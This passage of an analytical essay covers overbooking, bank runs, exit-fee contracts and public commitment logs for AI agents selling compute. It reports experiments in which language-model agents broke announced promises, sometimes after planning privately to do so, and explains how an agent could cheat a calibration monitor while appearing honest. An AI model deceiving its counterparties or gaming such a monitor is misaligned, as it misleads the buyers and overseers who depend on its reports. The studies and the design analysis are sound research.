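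Fixed shares could also have prevented the accident. With a recorded share of 40 hours, the second agent could not validly promise 100, and C could have seen that at 09:03 without knowing about the sale to B. However, one agent may run out of hours while the other still has some to sell. The company would then have to log a transfer before the agent that ran out could promise any more.

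## When is it efficient to promise more than one can deliver?

Fixed shares can leave hours idle, and so can buyers who book hours and don't use them. Sellers who expect some customers not to turn up often promise more than they have, as airlines do openly.

### 108 tickets for 100 seats

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, and each ticket holder turns up with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the airline sells 100 tickets, ten seats fly empty on average. If it sells 108, it can expect 108 × 0.9 = 97.2 passengers. More than 100 turn up whenever seven or fewer stay away, and the chance of that is

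Σ C(108, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁸⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 7, or about 14.3%.

The airline therefore has too many passengers on one flight in seven. On average, each flight has 3.1 empty seats and the airline turns away 0.27 passengers from it.

The best number of tickets depends on the cost E of an empty seat and the cost R of a refused passenger. One more ticket makes a difference only if its buyer turns up. That buyer fills a seat if fewer than 100 others have come, which saves E, and otherwise becomes one more refused passenger, which costs R. The airline should keep selling as long as

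P(at least 100 of the others turn up) < E / (E + R).

| Cost of a refused passenger, compared with an empty seat | Best number of tickets | Chance of refusing anyone |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 111 | 44% |
| 2 times | 109 | 23% |
| 4 times | 108 | 14% |
| 10 times | 107 | 8% |
| 100 times | 104 | 0.6% |

Even when refusing a passenger costs 100 times as much as flying an empty seat, the airline does better by selling four extra tickets. The calculation relies on passengers acting independently. If all 108 ticket holders travelled in pairs that either both showed up or both stayed away, an average of 97.2 people would still show up, but the chance of refusing someone would rise from 14% to 20%.

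### What a refused passenger gets

US law sets much of R. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 250—Oversales*, an airline that has oversold a flight must first ask for volunteers, who give up their seats for whatever payment they will accept. If too few come forward, it refuses passengers according to priority rules written in advance, which may consider check-in time or fare. On a domestic flight, it owes a refused passenger nothing if they will arrive at most an hour late, 200% of the one-way fare (up to $1,075) if they will arrive one to two hours late, and 400% (up to $2,150) if they will arrive later than that.

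For a $200 ticket and a long delay, the payment is $800. If an empty seat costs the airline one fare and the passenger's original fare covers the later flight, R is four times E, and the best number of tickets to sell is 108.

European compensation depends on distance. A reform the EU adopted in July 2026 keeps it at €250, €400 or €600, according to the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026). Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026), in *Air passengers' rights*, expect the new rules to apply from mid-2027.

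Airlines rarely have to deny passengers a seat against their will. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) counts 231.7 million passengers on the largest US airlines and their partners from April to June 2026. Of these, 70,998 gave up their seats voluntarily and 3,376 lost them involuntarily. The involuntary rate was 0.15 per 10,000 passengers, down from 0.33 a year earlier. Delta paid 27,806 volunteers and denied no one a seat involuntarily. Frontier found only 498 volunteers and refused seats to 1,016 other passengers.

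Better offers to volunteers seem to reduce involuntary bumping. After airport police dragged a passenger off a United flight in 2017, the airline said it would pay volunteers up to $10,000 to give up their seats. The Los Angeles Times' *Airline bumping rates continue to fall after passenger-dragging incident* (2017) reports that the industry's rate of involuntary bumping fell from 0.69 to 0.15 per 10,000 passengers within a year. Other policies changed at the same time, so the offers may explain only part of the drop.

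An airline can refuse passengers without having overbooked. JetBlue said in 2017 that it had never overbooked, yet it refused 0.02 passengers per 10,000 that summer. The official count includes people who lose their seats because the airline had to use a smaller plane. A monitor that recorded only the failed promise couldn't show whether overbooking or a smaller plane had caused it.

### Deposits that a bank can't repay all at once

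Banks also promise more than they can deliver at short notice. Customers may withdraw their deposits at any time, but the bank lends out most of the money and keeps only a fraction in cash, a practice called fractional-reserve banking. This works as long as few customers want their money on the same day.

The economists Diamond and Dybvig explained the benefit and the danger of promising more than one can deliver in their 1983 paper *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. In a simple version of their model, 100 people have $100 each. A $100 investment returns $200 after two years, but only the original $100 if the owner ends it after one. A quarter of the people will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance who they are.

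If everyone invests alone, those who need their money after one year get $100 and the others get $200. A bank can instead promise $120 to anyone who withdraws after one year. It pays 25 × $120 = $3,000, and the remaining $7,000 grows to $14,000, which gives the other 75 people about $187 each. People who dislike risk enough prefer this because it insures them against needing the money early.

But the bank has promised 100 people $120 each on demand, a total of $12,000, and its investments are worth only $10,000 after one year. If everyone asks for their money then, the first 83 get $120, the next gets $40, and the rest get nothing. Once 67 people withdraw, anyone who waits ends up with less than $120. A depositor who expects a run should therefore join it, even without needing the money, while one who expects calm should wait for the $187, so either expectation is self-fulfilling.

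Airlines face less danger of a run than banks do, since few people fly only because they expect others to. Buyers of computing might behave more like bank depositors if they held credits they could use on any day, because a rumour that the agent had oversold would give them a reason to use the credits at once.

### Would publishing the shortfall prevent a run?

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, publishing what a bank holds and owes makes no difference by itself, because depositors already know it. Real depositors know less, so publication could help them distinguish a sound bank from one with bad loans, and would discourage a bank from letting its reserves fall too far. But after an announcement, each depositor also knows that all the others have heard the same news.

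Silicon Valley Bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. In May 2009, by contrast, US regulators announced that ten of the 19 largest banks together needed about $75 billion more capital, and no run followed. The Treasury had already promised to provide whatever capital the banks couldn't raise privately.

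These cases suggest that a log should publish both a shortfall and what will happen if too many creditors claim at once. Diamond and Dybvig's bank could announce that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals in the first year. The other depositors then know that their $187 is safe and have no reason to rush. However, if 30 people need their money in the first year, five have to wait. Deposit insurance avoids this problem, but someone has to fund it.

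### Leaving a deal for a fee

An agent can also make a single promise that it may not keep, by reserving the right to leave if a better offer comes. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) consider it often impractical to list every event that would end a contract. They propose leveled commitment contracts, in which either party, typically a software agent, can leave by paying the other a fee agreed in advance. The higher the fee, the more strongly each party is committed.

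Suppose the agent sells B 70 hours for $700, payable on Friday, and either side may leave the deal by paying the other $250. B could buy the same hours elsewhere for $800. If another buyer, E, then offers the agent $1,200 for them, both the agent and B are better off if the agent leaves the deal with B. The agent keeps $950 after paying the fee, instead of earning $700. B receives $250 and pays $800 elsewhere, so its hours cost $550 instead of $700.

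The fee can also make a deal possible. If E's offer has a 70% chance of arriving and the hours would otherwise go unsold, the agent can expect 0.7 × $1,200 = $840 by waiting. It won't bind itself fully for less than that, and B won't pay more than $800. With the exit fee and a price of $700, the agent expects 0.3 × $700 + 0.7 × $950 = $875, and B expects to pay $595.

A problem arises when both sides want to leave. Suppose E has made its offer, but B's own customer has cancelled, so B can neither use the hours nor resell them. Both sides must decide by noon on Thursday, and the two fees cancel out if both leave.

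| | B leaves | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent leaves** | Agent gets $1,200, B pays nothing | Agent gets $950, B receives $250 |
| **Agent stays** | Agent gets $1,450, B pays $250 | Agent gets $700, B pays $700 |

Each side does best if the other leaves and pays the fee. But if both stay, B pays for hours it can't use and E's $1,200 is lost. In one equilibrium of this game, the agent leaves with probability 9/14 and B with probability 1/2, so both stay about 18% of the time. They could avoid both staying by agreeing to a release, but whichever side proposes one reveals that it wants to leave.

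Sandholm and Lesser (2002), in *Leveled-Commitment Contracting*, show that contracts that let a party leave by paying a penalty raise the expected payoffs of all parties, even when everyone decides strategically whether to leave. They compare several procedures for leaving, so designing such a contract includes setting the rules for who announces first.

### Efficient breach

Some legal scholars apply the same reasoning to contracts that have no exit fee. In their theory of efficient breach, a party should break a contract and pay for the other party's loss if it would gain more than that loss. Courts in common-law countries usually award expectation damages, which aim to leave the victim as well off as if the other party had performed. B would lose $100 by buying elsewhere, so the agent should sell to anyone who offers more than $800.

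The main objection is that damages often fall short of the loss. If B misses a deadline and loses $2,000 of business that it can't prove, a court might award only $100. The agent would gain $400 by selling to E, but the agent and B together would be $1,600 worse off. B also has to pay for the lawsuit. A moral objection is that the agent promised to supply the hours, not to either supply them or pay.

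An agreed fee partly answers both objections, because B knows about the choice and can ask for a fee that covers losses no court would recognise. Rasmusen, an economist, points to option contracts for cases where transaction costs make efficient breach too expensive. But the fee has to be close to the actual loss. With a $250 fee, the agent turns down a $900 offer for B's hours, even though they are worth only $800 to B. If B stood to lose $2,000, the same fee would make it too easy for the agent to back out.

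### What the log would have to record

A monitor that only added up promises would report all these practices as conflicts. It could treat them differently if each promise stated the alternative to delivery. An airline that promises a seat to 108 people on a 100-seat plane can't keep every promise if everyone comes. If each ticket instead promises a seat or $800, the promises are jointly consistent as long as the airline can pay up to 8 × $800 = $6,400.

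| What the entry states | Overbooked seat | Hours with an exit fee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of non-delivery | 0.3%, with at most 108 tickets sold | 70%, if the agent expects an offer like E's |
| Order of priority | Volunteers give way first, then the last to check in | A later buyer may displace B |
| Compensation | $800 | $250 |
| Creditor's agreement | The passenger's signature on these terms | B's signature on these terms |

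The chance of non-delivery means little without a limit on sales. With 108 tickets sold, the airline refuses about 0.28% of the passengers who turn up. If it then sold 120, it would refuse about 7%, and earlier buyers would face a risk they never accepted. A monitor can enforce the limit by counting entries in the log.

The order of priority shows buyers who would bear a shortage, and it prevents the agent from choosing favourites on Friday. Readers of the log need to know the compensation amount so they can check that the deposit is large enough. An airline pays an average of only about $218 in compensation per flight, but a deposit of that size would not cover even one refused passenger.

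Airlines disclose much less than this. US rules require airlines to post a notice at ticket desks that flights may be overbooked and that there is "a slight chance" of having no seat. The notice gives no figure for the particular flight, and nobody has to sign it. A log could require the creditor's signature on the actual terms. If C had signed for an unconditional 60 hours, the monitor would report a conflict even if the agent later claimed it had meant a 70% chance.

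### Can "probably" hide a lie?

A critic could reply that probabilistic promises give dishonest agents an excuse for any single failure. An agent that says it will deliver with 95% probability can fail any particular buyer and call it bad luck, and that failure alone can't prove the agent was dishonest.

A long record can expose an agent that lies about how likely it is to keep its promises. An agent is well calibrated if it keeps about 95% of the promises to which it gives a 95% chance. A dishonest agent might state 95% but deliver only 80% of the time.

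| Promises checked | Monitor objects at | Honest agents wrongly accused | Dishonest agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more failures | 1.6% | 59% |
| 100 | 11 or more failures | 1.1% | 99.4% |

The test works less well for rare failures. An agent that states a risk of 0.3% but fails 0.6% of the time will break about six promises in 1,000 instead of the expected three, but an honest agent would also break at least six about one time in twelve. The figures also hold only if failures are independent. If a power cut makes an honest agent break 20 promises in one afternoon, it will look dishonest unless the monitor counts the power cut as one event.

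An agent can also cheat and still pass a calibration test. Suppose it states a 95% chance of delivering each of 100 orders, then delivers 95 worth $10 each and fails on five worth $10,000 each. Its delivery rate matches its stated chance exactly. A monitor would have to test large orders separately or weight each failure by its value, and there may be too few large orders to show whether the agent is cheating. The agent could also state a 50% chance for every order and deliberately fail half its buyers. The test wouldn't detect this, but buyers could see the 50% before they signed and pay accordingly.

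## Does a public log make an agent's promises credible?

A buyer who can read an agent's promises in a log still has to decide whether to rely on them. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the person or agent who made it to keep. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, explains that people make their promises credible by deliberately giving up some freedom of choice, in a way that they can't undo and that the other side can see.

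### A bet on the price of a house

In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer when he says he won't go higher, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than not buying. Once the seller sees the bet, he can only take $16,000 or find another buyer.

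The bet works only if three conditions hold:

- The seller knows about it.
- The buyer would lose more by breaking his word than he would gain.
- No hidden agreement cancels that loss, such as a friend's promise to refund the $5,000.

A public log lets everyone see what an agent has promised. It also helps creditors find other promises that undercut theirs, as long as those are in the log too. But it doesn't make the agent lose anything by breaking a promise. That loss has to come from a deposit, a court, or customers who leave, and it has to outweigh the gain from cheating.

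Reputation also requires a record of the outcome. Schelling points out that people can stake their reputation on a position only if others will learn both the position and the outcome. The log shows only the promise. B could add a signed report of what it received on Friday, but it might falsely report a failure in order to claim part of the deposit. An independent usage record would be better evidence.

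### How a new promise lowers the value of an old one

If the agent sells 60 hours to C after selling 70 to B, its promise to B becomes less valuable, even though B had no part in the second deal. Economists call harm to someone outside a deal an externality. Acharya and Bisin (2014) study this externality in financial markets in *Counterparty risk externality* and, like Leitner, use AIG as an example. When investors learned in September 2008 that the insurer didn't have enough cash to support its guarantees on mortgage-backed products, each realised that its own guarantee was worth far less.

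In the paper's numerical example, sellers offer insurance against a bad event that has a 10% chance of happening. Each contract promises to pay 1 unit if the event happens, and the sellers will then have 10 units between them. If they have sold more than ten contracts, the buyers share the 10 units in proportion. Sellers who default also bear a cost for each contract, such as legal expenses or lost customers. Buyers can't see how many contracts a seller has sold, so the price can't depend on that number.

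When default costs the sellers 0.5 units per contract, they sell about 11 contracts and pay 91% of each claim. When it costs only 0.01, they sell about 548 and pay 2%. Buyers foresee this and pay less, so the price falls from 0.30 units to less than 0.01. Overselling therefore brings the sellers no extra money overall, and they still bear the cost of default. They would be better off if they could convince buyers that they would stop at ten contracts.

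If buyers could see each seller's total, the price would fall as soon as the total passed what the seller could pay, and overselling would be unprofitable. Acharya and Bisin prove that markets with visible totals are efficient, given the contracts available, while markets with hidden totals generally aren't. They also find that collateral reduces the problem without removing it. Paying hidden claims last in a bankruptcy, which is close to the reliance rule for unlogged promises, also reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

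The proof assumes that each trade becomes visible as the parties make it, but a log may publish only every five minutes. If sellers also buy from one another, buyers also need to know the totals for the sellers' suppliers, and for those suppliers' own suppliers. For example, if an agent plans to serve B with hours promised by another data centre, its promise to B is only as reliable as that data centre's promise.

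### Pricing the machine-hours

Suppose each hour is worth $10 to any buyer, and B has paid $700 for 70 of the agent's 100 hours. The agent then promises 60 hours to C. If it divides its hours in proportion to what it promised, B gets 70/130 of them, or 53.8 hours, and C gets 46.2.

| Situation | C pays | B's loss | Agent collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C doesn't know about B, and they share the hours | $600 | $162 | $1,300 |
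| C sees B's promise, and they share the hours | $462 | $162 | $1,162 |
| C sees B's promise, and B's hours come first | $300 | Nothing | $1,000 |

Letting C see the agent's promise to B saves C from paying too much but doesn't help B. C pays less for a share of hours that B has already bought, and the agent still makes $162 by overselling. B is safe only if earlier logged promises take priority over later ones, or if its contract gives it a refund when the agent's logged total passes 100.

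Buyers who expect overselling will offer less from the start. Suppose the agent can find buyers for 200 hours by Friday, and overselling will cost it $200 in complaints and lost business. At any price above $2 an hour, it gains by selling all 200. Buyers who know this but can't see how many hours it has sold expect to receive half of what they order, so they pay $5 an hour. The agent collects $1,000 and keeps $800 after the cost of overselling.

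With a log in which earlier promises take priority, buyers pay $10 for each of the first 100 hours and nothing for any more. The agent has no reason to oversell and earns the full $1,000, so the log is worth up to $200 to the agent itself.

An agent loses even more if its customers can't use part of an order. If B's job needs all 70 hours, the 35 it expects to receive are worthless to it, so B won't buy at any price. An honest agent would lose the sale too, because it couldn't show B that it had stopped selling at 100 hours.

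### Public promises that cost nothing to break

These prices work only if agents respond to incentives. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, treat promises when nobody penalises them for breaking one. The models played six games with three to five players. In one game, each player has five tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three players, a player gets back only half a token for each one contributed. Everyone would gain if all contributed everything, but each player does best by contributing nothing.

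The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its action privately. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers assigned these promises rather than letting the models choose them. They tested every possible announcement, including some that no sensible player would make, and told the models to maximise their payout. Each game lasted one round, so breaking a promise had no later consequences. Some models may have ignored the announcement. A player that always kept its tokens would break five of the six possible promises in the pool game, or 83%, which is the share GPT-5 broke.

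Some broken promises didn't hurt the other players. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

The experiment therefore tests publicity without a penalty, and suggests that publicity alone achieves little. It isn't evidence about a log with deposits, or about promises that agents choose to make. When explaining their choices, most models usually showed little sign of noticing that they were breaking a promise. A company could guard against this by having ordinary software check the agent's current commitments before each action.

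### Ten rounds with the same players

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. The models chose their own promises and played ten rounds with the same partners. After each round, they saw what everyone had announced and done, and gave each other trust scores that they could use in the next round.

How often a model broke its promises depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke them in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where one player had to take a loss for everyone. Llama's rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the broken promises followed a private plan that the model had written before making the promise.

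A shared history sometimes made announcements more honest. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap meal costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, while an expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each gains $3. One diner who switches to the expensive meal raises their own gain to $6.80, but if everyone switches, each gains only $2.

When all five players were Claude, every one broke its promise in the first round. Only 6% did in the second round, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its promises in every round. The experiment had no comparison group that played without a history, so other causes may explain part of Claude's change.

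Honest announcements didn't necessarily lead to cooperation. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, both models began by promising cheap meals and ordering expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they announced their expensive orders truthfully. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but each player still earned $2 instead of $3. A log that scored agents only on whether they kept their promises would rate these players highly, even though they promised only to order expensive meals.

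Trusting announcements could also reduce an agent's earnings. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned $2.62. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others promised to do so, but the others then ordered expensive ones. An agent that treats logged promises as binding would be vulnerable in the same way if other agents did not. The log would therefore need to record what each entry obliges an agent to do and what the agent loses if it doesn't do it.

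### When a contract enforces itself

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language-model agents negotiate their own contracts. The agents cross a small board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's help. They can agree to supply chips for some of each other's later steps, but either can later refuse. Without a contract, the agents withheld 32% of the chips they had promised. Across the six models, the rate ranged from 1% to 94%.

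The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. With a formal contract, a judge model turned their agreement into a list of squares and payments. Once both players had accepted the list, a program made each payment automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. With a prose contract, the judge model reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the contract covered the move. If it did, the payment was also automatic.

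On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a formal contract and 46% with a prose one. Models with a prose contract seem to have believed that it settled more than it did. Poor enforcement doesn't explain why they did worse. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four steps needed per game, so the players had to arrange the rest during the game. They made only 1.4 further offers per game after a prose contract, compared with 3.0 after a formal one. When models with a prose contract refused to trade, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time.

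The formal contracts worked by enforcing payments, so their success is better evidence for deposits and escrow than for a log. Wyse and colleagues didn't test a contract that was recorded but not enforced. They also paired each model only with a copy of itself and ran most models once per board.

### Readers need to know how to use a record

A record of past behaviour can help only if agents act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. A project went ahead if at least four agents, including its proposer, supported it. One agent's secret goal was to have every negotiation fail. After each project, each agent updated its private scores of how much it trusted the others.

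One scoring method resembles what a log could calculate. The model counts another agent's good and bad acts, g and b, and a formula converts them into a score. In its basic form, the formula is

score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

An agent with eight good acts and no bad ones scores 9/10, while a newcomer scores 1/2. The version in the experiment also gave less weight to older acts. In the main tests, it ranked the saboteur lowest in at least 89% of assessments.

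But the agents reached significantly more agreements only when the researchers also told them how to use the scores. With these instructions, Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than without scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited much less, although it formed the most accurate scores. Random scores with the same instructions did not significantly increase agreement.

The scores measured general trust, not whether agents kept their promises. Still, the result suggests that buyers' agents would need explicit rules for using a log, such as never paying for more hours than the seller has left after earlier promises.

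### Escrow and smart contracts

Escrow and smart contracts can protect a buyer without showing it what the seller has promised to others. In escrow, a neutral service holds B's $700 and pays the agent only for the hours it delivers. If the agent sells 130 hours but can deliver only 100, it collects $1,000 and gains nothing by overselling. A smart contract can do the same automatically for assets on a blockchain. It can also exchange two such assets in a single step, so neither party has to go first.

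| Device | How it helps B | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log alone | Warns B that Friday is oversold | A complete record and the true capacity | The agent may have nothing to lose |
| Log with a deposit | Makes overselling costly | Proof that the agent broke the rules | B's loss may exceed the deposit |
| Escrow | Returns B's money if the hours don't arrive | Someone to confirm delivery | B still has no machines on Friday |
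| Smart contract that holds the hours as tokens | Blocks a second sale | Machines that run only for token holders | The machines may fail |

Escrow would return B's $700, but it wouldn't make up for any business B lost by missing a deadline. An early warning from the log would give B time to buy hours elsewhere, but escrow protects B's payment even if the agent sold C's hours in secret. The two therefore work well together, although escrow leaves the agent without cash until Friday.

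A smart contract also removes a weakness of Schelling's bet. The seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, since the third party would get nothing if the buyer kept his word. Nobody can bargain with a program like this unless its terms allow it. But if a machine breaks down and B is happy to wait until Saturday, the program will still take the agent's deposit unless the contract lets B sign a release. Wyse and colleagues likewise caution that formal contracts may work less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

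### Credible threats and cartels

Anything that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Schelling's buyer uses his bet to get the house for $4,000 less than it is worth to him, at the seller's expense. Suppose the agent threatens to stop supplying B if B also buys from a rival. Carrying out the threat would cost the agent $2,000 in lost sales, so B has little reason to believe it. But if the agent locks up $3,000 that it will forfeit if B buys from the rival and the agent keeps supplying B, carrying out the threat becomes cheaper than backing down. If B gives in, the agent gets its money back, so the threat costs it almost nothing.

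Companies could also use a log to keep prices high. Suppose two data centres agree to charge $15 an hour, and each sells 50 hours for a total of $750. If one secretly charged $14, it could attract all the buyers and sell 100 hours for $1,400. It would gain $650, and the prospect of such gains often makes price agreements unstable. But if each centre has to log its sales and put up a $1,000 deposit, which it forfeits if it breaks the agreement, the other will notice the discount and the cheat will lose more than it gained.

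Publishing prices may raise them even without a formal agreement. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual concrete producers' prices to encourage competition. Prices rose 15% to 20% within a year, and economists who studied the case suspected that the figures had helped producers coordinate.

A log could block the simplest threats by requiring every commitment to have a creditor who can release the debtor. If an agent threatening B had to name B as the creditor, B would release the agent immediately. But the agent could name an accomplice instead, as Schelling's buyer did when he made his bet with a third party. The operator could refuse entries that look like threats, but a promise not to supply D may be worded the same way whether it gives B ordinary exclusivity or is part of a boycott.

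Readable entries give regulators some protection, because a cartel that logs its agreement openly creates signed evidence against itself. Sealed entries weaken that protection. If the two data centres give only each other the keys to their price entries, each can check that the other isn't cheating, while the regulator sees only random numbers.

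## Would fast public logs set off races to commit first?

If a log makes demands credible, each side in a negotiation has a reason to publish its demand first. Suppose two data centres could together win an order worth $100,000 that neither can fill alone. Each can hold out for $60,000 or stay flexible. The table shows the first data centre's share, then the second's.

| | Second holds out | Second is flexible |
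|---|---|---|
| **First holds out** | Nothing, nothing | $60,000, $40,000 |
| **First is flexible** | $40,000, $60,000 | $50,000, $50,000 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the first data centre irrevocably commits to taking $60,000 and the second sees this in time, the second can get either $40,000 or nothing, so it takes the $40,000. The first then gains $10,000 over an even split. But if both commit to $60,000 before either sees the other's commitment, neither can back down and both lose the order.

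A monitor that checks each debtor separately would miss this clash, because each data centre can keep its own commitment by refusing the deal. To find it, the monitor would have to compare demands by different parties, so each entry would need to identify the order it concerns.

### Committing before thinking

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warned that advanced AI systems could get caught in races to commit first. His argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how their current options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it expects this to invite too many more. It therefore benefits from committing early and is worse off if it learns that another agent has already committed.

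"First" doesn't have to mean first by the clock, because what matters is what an agent knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own. If the second data centre refuses to read the log, it can commit to $60,000 as though nobody had gone before it. A timestamp on every entry therefore wouldn't settle the race. (*Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025) reports laboratory experiments on when people turn down free information in strategic situations.)

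The pressure to be early can make agents commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define a fair demand differently, and end up at war. Such differences can arise even in simple cases. Suppose two companies are dividing 100 machine-hours. The first values each hour at $10, while the second values each at $20 but can use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains and gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each company the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so the first gets about 67 hours. If the first commits to 67 and the second to 50, they claim 117 hours in total, and each considers the other a bully.

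Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and wasn't certain the problem was big. He expected AI systems to be more prone to it than people because they could bind themselves by changing their own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives companies another reason to leave negotiations to AI agents.

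### When a faster log makes clashes more common

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands during that delay.

A faster log would shorten the delay but also make committing early more attractive. A simple model illustrates how these effects compare, though its numbers are invented and it is not a published result.

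Suppose both data centres learn of the order at 10:00. One that decides to hold out needs time to work out its demand and sign it, and this is equally likely to take any time up to T = 60 minutes. Its rival can't see the commitment for another d minutes, which includes the time until publication and the time the rival needs to find, check and understand the entry. A data centre that sees the other's commitment before signing its own accepts $40,000. If they sign within d minutes of each other, they clash. When both try to hold out, the chance of a clash is

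q = 1 − (1 − d/T)².

Each then gets (1 − q) × $50,000 on average. If q is below 20%, this is more than the $40,000 from staying flexible, so both always try. If q is higher, each tries with probability 0.2/q in equilibrium, and they lose the order with probability 0.04/q.

| Delay d | Chance of a clash if both try | How often each tries | Chance of losing the order | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
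| 60 minutes or more | 100% | 20% | 4% | $48,000 |
| 15 minutes | 44% | 46% | 9% | $45,400 |
| 5 minutes | 16% | 100% | 16% | $42,000 |
| 1 minute | 3.3% | 100% | 3.3% | $48,300 |
| 1 second | 0.06% | 100% | 0.06% | $49,970 |

As the delay gets shorter, clashes become more common at first and then rare. A long delay discourages both sides from holding out, because the other may be doing the same unseen. A shorter delay makes holding out safer, so more agents try it. Clashes are most common when the delay d is about a tenth of T, or roughly six minutes here. The data centres do better with the log than without it only if the delay is under about 73 seconds.

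Faster publication alone may not set off a race. If a demand is in ordinary language and the rival needs ten minutes to interpret it, cutting publication time from five minutes to one second reduces the total delay, d, from 15 minutes to about ten. In this model, that raises the chance of losing the order from 9% to 13%.

The agents may also decide faster. Only the ratio of d to T matters, so nothing changes if the log and the agents both become ten times as fast. Agents gain more from hurrying when others can see their commitments quickly. With a one-minute delay, a data centre that commits at exactly 10:00, while its rival still takes up to an hour, gets $59,000 on average instead of $48,300. With a half-hour delay, it would get only $30,000 by committing at 10:00. But if both hurry and T falls to ten minutes, a one-minute delay produces clashes 19% of the time instead of 3.3%.

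A public log also shows each commitment to everyone at once. A data centre negotiating separate deals with ten others could publish one demand and gain $10,000 from each of them that yields. But if it commits at 10:00, the chance that at least one of the ten commits during the first minute is about 15%, compared with under 2% for a single rival.

These figures assume that the data centres are equally matched, meet once and always yield to a commitment they see in time. The figures don't show how often real agents would clash, but they suggest that a faster log isn't necessarily safer.

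### Yielding to the earlier entry

The visibility that encourages races can also help agents avoid clashes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes that AIs that can verify each other's decision procedures might find aggressive commitments more attractive, but they could also verify cooperative commitments.

For example, each data centre could commit to demanding $60,000 unless the other's demand comes earlier in the log, in which case it accepts $40,000. If both include this exception, they can't clash. But a data centre that leaves it out has an advantage over one that includes it. The exception also makes racing safer, so agents would spend even more on being first.

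An agent can also make its commitment depend on what the other side commits to, but as with programs that read each other, this doesn't determine whose terms prevail. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that such conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' conditional commitments may be incompatible.

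Some conditional commitments remove the reward for committing first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of an agreement among US states to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same commitment. A state that signs early gains no power over the others, because its commitment has no effect until enough of them join.

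A log could also make every demand provisional for an hour. If both data centres demanded $60,000, they would discover the clash while they could still withdraw. This works only if neither can bind itself sooner by other means, such as locking a deposit on a separate blockchain. Even then, each might wait for the other to withdraw, so they could end up playing Chicken again when the hour runs out.

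### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every party does at least as well as before, no matter how the agents would have bargained. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) illustrates this with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert. If both send armies to demand it, they go to war and each country loses 3 points. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 points and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

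The countries can do better by telling their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as though it still meant losing 3 points. The representatives face the same choices as before, so they should make the same demands. But when they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 point.

The data centres could do the same by telling their agents to treat a clash as the loss of the order, while agreeing to split the order evenly if one occurs. The agents have to keep avoiding a clash as if it would really lose them the order. If they cared about the actual $50,000, holding out would always be the better choice, and both would hold out.

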